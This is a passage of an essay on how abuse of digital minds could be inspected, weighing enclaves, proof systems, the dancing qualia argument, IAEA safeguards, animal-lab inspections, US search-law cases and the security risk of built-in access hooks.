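A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has defined torture precisely enough. A proof about an activity log is also unreliable if the log is, and it can't show that there is no second, hidden computer. Garfinkel notes that it is much harder to prove that something exists nowhere in a country than to prove that it exists somewhere. One efficient type of proof also needs a setup that produces secret data, known as "toxic waste", which someone could use to forge proofs. The people who run the setup have to convince everybody else that they have destroyed this data, which is as difficult as proving that nobody kept the inspector's memories, and for the same reason. A newer type of proof avoids this problem, but in 2018 its proofs took up about 1,000 times as much storage.

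A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program on data which even the computer's owner can't see. For example, two millionaires might want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. Each sends an encrypted figure to the enclave. The program inside decrypts both figures, reports who is richer and erases them. An inspection program in an enclave could examine a mind's thoughts in the same way.

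Petrie and colleagues see sealed hardware as a substitute for a trusted third party. Ideally, they write, such a party would inspect rival countries' AI projects and share only its general findings, but the major powers would struggle to agree on one. Relying on an enclave means trusting the company that made it and the strength of its seal. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, including recent ones, often by using physical access to the machine, which the owner of a mind host would always have. As of April 2025, enclaves on AI chips also couldn't protect a job spread across several chips, as a large mind might be, although Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would.

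Enclaves could also hide a torturer's activity from inspectors. Cloud companies offer them to customers who don't want the data centre's operator to see their data, and someone abusing digital minds would want the same secrecy. Inspection would then work only if every enclave large enough to run a mind had an inspection hook, a place inside it reserved for the inspector. A thief who got into that place could see what the enclave was supposed to hide.

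### Could the inspector recognise suffering?

An inspector that keeps everything it sees private is still useless if it can't tell whether a mind is suffering or content. Bradley and Saad have proposed a strategy, Access Monitor Prevent, to ensure that someone can tell. Society would allow an advanced digital system (roughly, one that might be conscious) only if people could work out what it was feeling from what its parts were doing. They would then monitor the system and prevent it from entering any state associated with suffering in humans.

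To qualify, a system must be "functionally connected" to a normal human. This means that a series of small changes could in principle turn one into the other, with the system working in the same way at every stage. Nobody has to carry out the changes. Bradley and Saad defend the test with the "dancing qualia" argument, which comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The argument goes roughly like this:

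1. While you look at a red apple, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job.
2. Assume that the finished chip brain would have a very different experience and see the apple as green. At some point in the series, then, replacing a small part of the brain must change the colour you see.
3. The surgeons install a switch at that point, so that they can go back and forth between the neurons and the chips. The apple now flickers between red and green for you.
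4. The chips do the same job as the neurons, so you behave in the same way throughout. If anyone asks, you answer that nothing has changed.
5. It is hard to believe that a rational person could fail to notice such a flicker. The chip brain's experience is therefore probably much like yours.

If this works for colours, it should work for pain. A brain emulation in the state that goes with agony in humans would be in agony, and an inspector could look for that state without relying on what the mind said.

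A critic can reply that noticing is one of the brain's jobs. If the chips do every job exactly as the neurons did, you would report no change whatever happened to your experience, so the lack of a report wouldn't prove that your experience had stayed the same. Bradley and Saad would answer that if minds could be this badly wrong about themselves while working normally, it would be luck that evolution produced rational people like us rather than equally capable but deluded ones. This answer is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement of plausibility that no experiment could confirm, because the subject would give the same answers either way.

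The argument also rules out only large differences in experience. An experience of red might shift to one of green through a series of changes too slight to notice, although Bradley and Saad limit this possibility by letting each step replace up to a tenth of the system. They accept that a digital mind's experiences could differ slightly from a human's. An inspector who relied on the argument could therefore rule out agony more confidently than mild discomfort.

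The strategy's narrow scope is a bigger problem for inspectors. Bradley and Saad think it suits brain emulations but would exclude advanced AIs made by machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, because these are very unlikely to work the way a human brain does. If a country adopted the strategy before anyone had made minds by machine learning, its inspectors could report any advanced system that failed the test without deciding whether it was suffering. They would still need a way to apply the test without building the series of changes, and nobody has one yet. In a country that already had many machine-learning minds, the test would give inspectors no way to read them.

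A sadist could also edit an emulation so that the test no longer applied to it. Bradley and Saad point out that just removing a digital brain's "pain centre" would break its functional connection to humans. Redesigning a victim to feel more pain than any human can would presumably break it too, so the most badly abused minds might be the hardest to assess. Bradley and Saad consider using a mind that passes the test, after a slight modification, as the starting point for another round. If each round added 1 per cent to a mind's memory, 70 rounds would double it. They admit that with each round, people would have weaker grounds for thinking they knew what the mind felt.

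An owner might also train a mind to hide its distress. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that work on AIs trained to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem.

### Being read and being made to forget

Bostrom and Shulman say only that their inspector needn't leak any legitimately private information to the outside world. A digital mind could believe this and still object to being read. If a landlady read her lodger's diary while he was out, told nobody and forgot it by evening, the lodger would lose nothing he could ever detect, but most people would say she had wronged him.

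American law offers some support for the opposite view. Garfinkel explains that the Supreme Court has traditionally not counted a dog's sniff as a search, as long as the dog accurately reports only illegal things and isn't trespassing on the target's property. An inspector that reported only crimes would meet the first condition but might fail the second, because it would have to enter the host.

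A sniffer dog can detect drugs without learning what else is in the bag. Similarly, a virus scanner reads every file on a laptop, but hardly anyone feels spied on, because the software doesn't understand the letters it scans. An inspector that could recognise misery in an unfamiliar mind would have to understand much of what that mind was thinking, so its search would be more intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", for instance by inferring their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If so, an inspector that reads thoughts directly violates the mind's privacy even if it later erases what it learned.

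Inspecting a mind without its consent can sometimes be justified. Doctors examine unconscious patients without asking them, because the patients would probably agree and the danger is serious. The same reasoning would justify reading a mind when there were signs of abuse, but it is much weaker for a routine check of a million minds that are probably fine. Inspectors could ask those minds for permission and give the ones that refused a shallower check, such as a private conversation. But they couldn't treat a refusal as final, because an owner might have edited the mind to refuse.

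If the inspector is a mind, it has interests too. Erasing its memory could mean restoring it to its state before the inspection, or deleting a copy made for the job. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. He cites a survey of philosophers on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

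If an inspector spent eight hours of its own time with each of 1,000 minds, restoring it afterwards to its state before the inspection would erase 11 months of its life, including any friendships it had made. The authorities could instead use 1,000 copies of the inspector for eight hours each and then delete them, but anyone who thinks that deleting a copy kills somebody would count that as 1,000 deaths.

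Bostrom and Shulman's advice about current AIs is hard to reconcile with an inspector that forgets. They recommend permanently storing the full state of the most advanced systems, preferably at the moment each instance ends, so that people can revive them later and give them better lives. Storing an inspector's state when it ends would preserve everything it had read. Storing its state from just before the inspection would keep the minds' secrets and let the inspector live on, but the inspector would lose whatever had happened to it since.

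Bostrom and Shulman also hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it. An AI inspector could agree beforehand to forget what it saw, but it would be agreeing without knowing what that would be. After finding a prisoner, it might badly want to remember her, or doubt that a one-bit verdict would be enough to save her. Designers could create an inspector that never had such doubts, but Bostrom and Shulman distrust consent engineered in this way. Software that isn't conscious would be better wherever it can do the job, and it should be enough for counting copies or checking licences. Nobody knows whether it could reliably recognise suffering in a mind unlike any it had examined before.

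## Where does the comparison with encryption break down?

Encryption on a phone protects the person who uses it, so Abelson and colleagues could object to exceptional access on behalf of nearly everyone with a phone. Security on a computer that runs digital minds protects its owner in the same way, but if the owner is torturing those minds, it also protects him from anyone who might stop him.

Strong encryption can hide evidence of child abuse, but other people may still meet the child, whereas a digital mind may never meet anyone except its owner. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the lessons of encryption apply to computers that run digital minds.

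The security that keeps inspectors out of a host computer also protects the mind running on it from kidnappers. A mind with a decent owner benefits from that security much as a phone's user benefits from encryption, and building in access for inspectors would make that mind less safe. The comparison with phones would be nearly exact if digital minds controlled their own hosts. It is weakest when someone else owns the mind, so a law could require deeper access to hosts controlled by owners than to hosts controlled by the minds themselves. Inspectors would still have to check who controlled each host, because a cruel owner would claim that his minds controlled theirs.

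### What a cruel owner can already do

Before a government requires escrow, a phone's user may be the only person who can read it. A digital mind on someone else's computer has much less protection, because the computer's owner can already read, copy, edit or delete it. If the owner is torturing the mind, a thief who also gains access may do it little further harm.

An inspection hook could help a mind that is being tortured, but anyone who stole the means to use every hook could hurt all the minds, not just those that one cruel owner has. Suppose 1,000 owners have 1,000 minds each, and one owner in 100 is cruel to all of his. Without inspection, 10,000 of the million minds suffer each year. If hooks ended all this cruelty but carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a theft that harmed all million minds just as badly, the expected number of victims would still be 10,000 a year.

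On these figures, the hook does more good than harm only if the yearly chance of such a theft is below 1 per cent. If one owner in ten were cruel, the limit would be 10 per cent. If inspectors missed half the cruelty, each limit would halve. Averages also leave out how the harm is spread across years, which many people would care about. With the hook, most years would have no victims, but about one year in a century would have a million.

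### Seals, cameras and visits

Police usually want to read messages without the suspect knowing, so access has to be built in. Inspectors could instead walk into the building that houses the computers running digital minds, and governments have long experience with that kind of inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares part of this work to auditing a bank. A government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, then count, weigh and measure the material. They also check that the plant matches the design the government submitted, and they may take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. To maintain what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" between visits, inspectors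 use seals and cameras that help show whether anyone has tampered with the material.

Operators of nuclear plants have to accept cameras in their plants and let outsiders examine their accounts. But a seal doesn't let the agency run the plant, and stealing the camera footage wouldn't give a thief any uranium.

Equipment like that used to monitor uranium could show that nobody had brought in more computers or tampered with a meter at a mind host. It would be much worse at keeping track of minds, because minds can be copied and uranium can't. Inspectors who find the same 100 kilograms of uranium in March and June know that none has gone missing, but if they find the same 100 digital minds, somebody may still have sent copies of all of them elsewhere.

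Iraq hid nuclear material and work from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors by leaving them out of its declaration. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas they inspected covered not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). A British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under inspection (Hansard, 1991). After the war, inspectors learned of nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that Iraq had never reported and a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons.

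Even with the Security Council behind them, the inspectors struggled to find the equipment. Iraq kept one team out of a military camp for three days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. The team then went to another camp without warning. Guards refused to let it in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Its nearly 100 heavy vehicles were carrying the missing equipment. The owner of a mind host could send his victims elsewhere over a network cable, and inspectors watching the site would not see the transfer.

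Another clue for the inspectors was that a site outside the declared programme, which supposedly made electrical transformers, had a far larger electricity supply than that work required. Power use could also lead inspectors to an undeclared mind host, though it wouldn't show what the computers were doing.

The IAEA later gained broader access in countries that agreed to it, but proving that nothing is hidden remains difficult. The agency reported that it applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024 and concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared. The EU gave the same figure in a statement to the agency's board in June 2026.

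In Iran, the inspectors know about many of the sites but can't get in. They left after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency no longer knows the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impossible. In November 2026 four Western governments pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned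 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A government inspecting mind hosts on its own territory could send the police if an owner refused, so it wouldn't have this second problem. But an owner with something to hide wouldn't register the computer, so the government would still have the problem seen in Iraq.

### Inspecting laboratory animals

Inspectors of animal laboratories look for something closer to what a welfare inspector of digital minds would look for. In Britain they can arrive unannounced, look at the animals and their cages, and check that the experiments match the licence. A visit intrudes on the laboratory but leaves behind no equipment that a thief could use.

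Inspectors' visits can miss cruelty, however. In 1997 Channel 4 broadcast undercover film of staff hitting beagles at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British testing company. The evidence came from a reporter who had taken a job there, not from an inspector. Staff presumably behave better when they know an inspector is in the building.

In other cases inspectors find the problem and little happens. From July 2021, American government inspectors recorded dozens of violations at a site in Virginia where the company Envigo bred beagles for research. The Justice Department didn't go to court until May 2022, and about 4,000 dogs were eventually moved to shelters and new homes. American law also excludes rats and mice bred for research from its definition of an animal, so these inspectors can't protect the animals that laboratories use most. A law on digital minds could similarly exclude the most common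 kinds, especially if their owners helped write it.

An inspector may see a beagle limp or flinch, but a computer looks the same whatever it is running. Inspectors would therefore need software to look inside a computer that hosts digital minds. They could bring their own equipment and remove it after each visit, but the computer would still need a suitable port, so this would reduce the security risk without eliminating it.

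### A tenant, a junkyard and lobster boats

American courts have had to decide when officials may inspect private property without suspecting anyone. In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector asked to see a tenant's rooms during a routine annual inspection. The tenant refused because the inspector had no warrant, refused again on two later visits, and faced prosecution. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the tenant had the right to insist on a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), it applied the same rule to a locked warehouse.

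But the court made these warrants fairly easy to get. Housing inspectors don't have to suspect a problem in a particular home, as long as they have good reasons for inspecting the area. The judges noted that some dangers, such as faulty wiring, can't be seen from outside, which is equally true of abuse inside a computer. They also relied on housing inspections being impersonal and not looking for evidence of crime. Searching a mind's thoughts for torture would be personal and would look for evidence of crime. The ruling therefore supports routine checks of licences or numbers much better than it supports routine reading of minds.

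The judges also worried that criminals might get into homes by posing as officials, and security researchers have a similar worry about exceptional access. A tenant can ask to see the warrant and telephone the court, but a chip can check only that the request carries a valid signature, which a thief could produce with a stolen key.

Owners of closely regulated businesses have less protection. In 1982 five plainclothes police officers inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

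- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary, for instance because applying for one might warn the owner.
- The law does the work of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

A licensing law for mind hosts could probably meet these conditions. But the court's reasoning depends partly on the owner having chosen to enter a regulated trade, and the minds on a host may have made no such choice. Their position is more like that of the San Francisco tenant, who lived in part of a building that the inspector said wasn't licensed for housing.

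New York's highest court had struck down the junkyard law, reasoning that it really gave police a convenient way to look for stolen goods. In 1992 the court rejected the exception in *New York v. Burger* under the state constitution. *Junking the Fourth Amendment* criticises *Burger* for weakening privacy in both business and personal premises.

The exception has since spread from visits to permanent devices. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a tracker that transmits their position whenever they are in the water. Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Amicus Brief*, object that the tracker reports once a minute, even on personal trips. The state's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that the device transmits only the boat's position. Noyes (2025), in *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, reports that a federal appeals court upheld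 the rule in November 2025 and called the searches "minimally intrusive". Frank Thompson, one of the lobstermen, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The tracker is a reasonable model for a shallow inspection hook, because it can't read the crew's messages or steer the boat. But the case weakens the argument that visits are a safe alternative to built-in access, because a government that starts with visits may later find a permanent device cheaper, and the courts may allow it.

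### Persons instead of records

Some differences between phones and mind hosts make the warnings about government access to encrypted systems more serious. Unlike a phone, which holds records about people, a mind host holds the people themselves, so a breach could kill them. If a small risk of exposing everyone's messages is unacceptable, the same risk of mass murder seems much worse.

However, the victims of a cruel owner are also persons, so the harm from not inspecting is greater too. If theft and undetected cruelty both become 1,000 times as bad, whichever was worse before is still worse. The higher stakes are more relevant to what kind of access to build than to whether to build it. An inspector can find a victim by reading, but a thief would need the power to alter or delete minds to commit mass murder remotely. Inspectors' access could therefore be read-only, and the authorities could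 send people to carry out a rescue. A thief who gained read-only access could still kidnap minds by copying them.

Mistakes in chips also last longer. A messaging company can remove a dangerous feature with an update, but some faults in a chip remain until the owner replaces it. Suppose engineers settle a hook's design in 2027, the chip goes on sale in 2029 and owners use it for six years. The design would have to withstand attackers in 2035, who will probably have far better AI than anyone has now.

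Supporters of hooks can reply that hardware takes so long to change that work should start early, since a government that waited until digital minds were common would be left with years of chips without hooks. O'Gara and colleagues point to these long lead times and suggest that researchers develop tools that governments can later choose whether to use. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific, permanent choices early. Designing and testing hooks now would fit both pieces of advice, but requiring one in every chip would not, at least while people still disagree about whether any digital minds exist.

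### Three hundred data centres or a billion homes

Much of the case against exceptional access depends on scale, because a mandate would cover billions of phones and serve thousands of police agencies. If digital minds need large data centres, there might be only a few hundred places to inspect.

Nuclear inspection gives a rough idea of the work involved. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors, who spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field covering about 1,300 sites. That is roughly 11 days per site and 51 days per inspector. The table applies the same rates to 300 licensed data centres. It also shows a billion home computers, each inspected for only one hour. The numbers of minds are invented for the comparison.

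| | 300 data centres | A billion home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection time per site each year | 11 days | 1 hour |
| Total inspection time each year | 3,300 days | 125 million days |
| Inspectors needed | 65 | About 2.5 million |
| Digital minds | 300 million (a million per centre) | 10,000 (one computer in 100,000 runs one) |

With 300 data centres to inspect, a permanent access point for reading digital minds would be hard to justify. It would save the salaries of some of the 65 inspectors and allow checks between visits, but it would also give thieves a way to reach 300 million minds. Seals, meters and surprise visits could provide some of the same oversight with less risk.

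Inspectors could not realistically visit a billion homes. Even visiting one in 1,000 at random each year would take about 2,500 staff, and someone hiding a digital mind would have only about a 1 per cent chance of a visit in ten years. Only hooks built into every computer could cover all homes, so the practical need for hooks is greatest where the security objection is also strongest. On the table's figures, the government would open 100,000 home computers for every mind it might protect, and most of those computers would hold only the owners' photographs, letters and bank details. Searching particular homes on suspicion would miss some victims but spare nearly everyone else.

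The balance would change if digital minds were common in homes. If one home computer in ten ran one, homes would contain 100 million of them, a quarter of the total. Leaving them all uninspected would be much harder to defend, but if home computers had the hook, anyone who stole it could expose those 100 million minds as well as a billion people's files.

Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. Bostrom and Shulman wrote that the largest AI models at the time, such as GPT-3, were approaching the computational scale of a mouse's brain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at four bits each, they would take up about 88 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of some expensive home computers. This suggests that a mind of similar size might not need a data centre, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 is a mind. Chips sold for home computers can also be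 used in place of data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms.

Inspecting only data centres could also change where minds run. According to *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, rules that protect digital minds could drive developers abroad, just as preventive rules could. A sadist with one victim might move it to a home computer, while a company with a million minds would need another data centre, perhaps in a country that allowed no inspections. Inspectors from elsewhere would then need that country's permission to enter.
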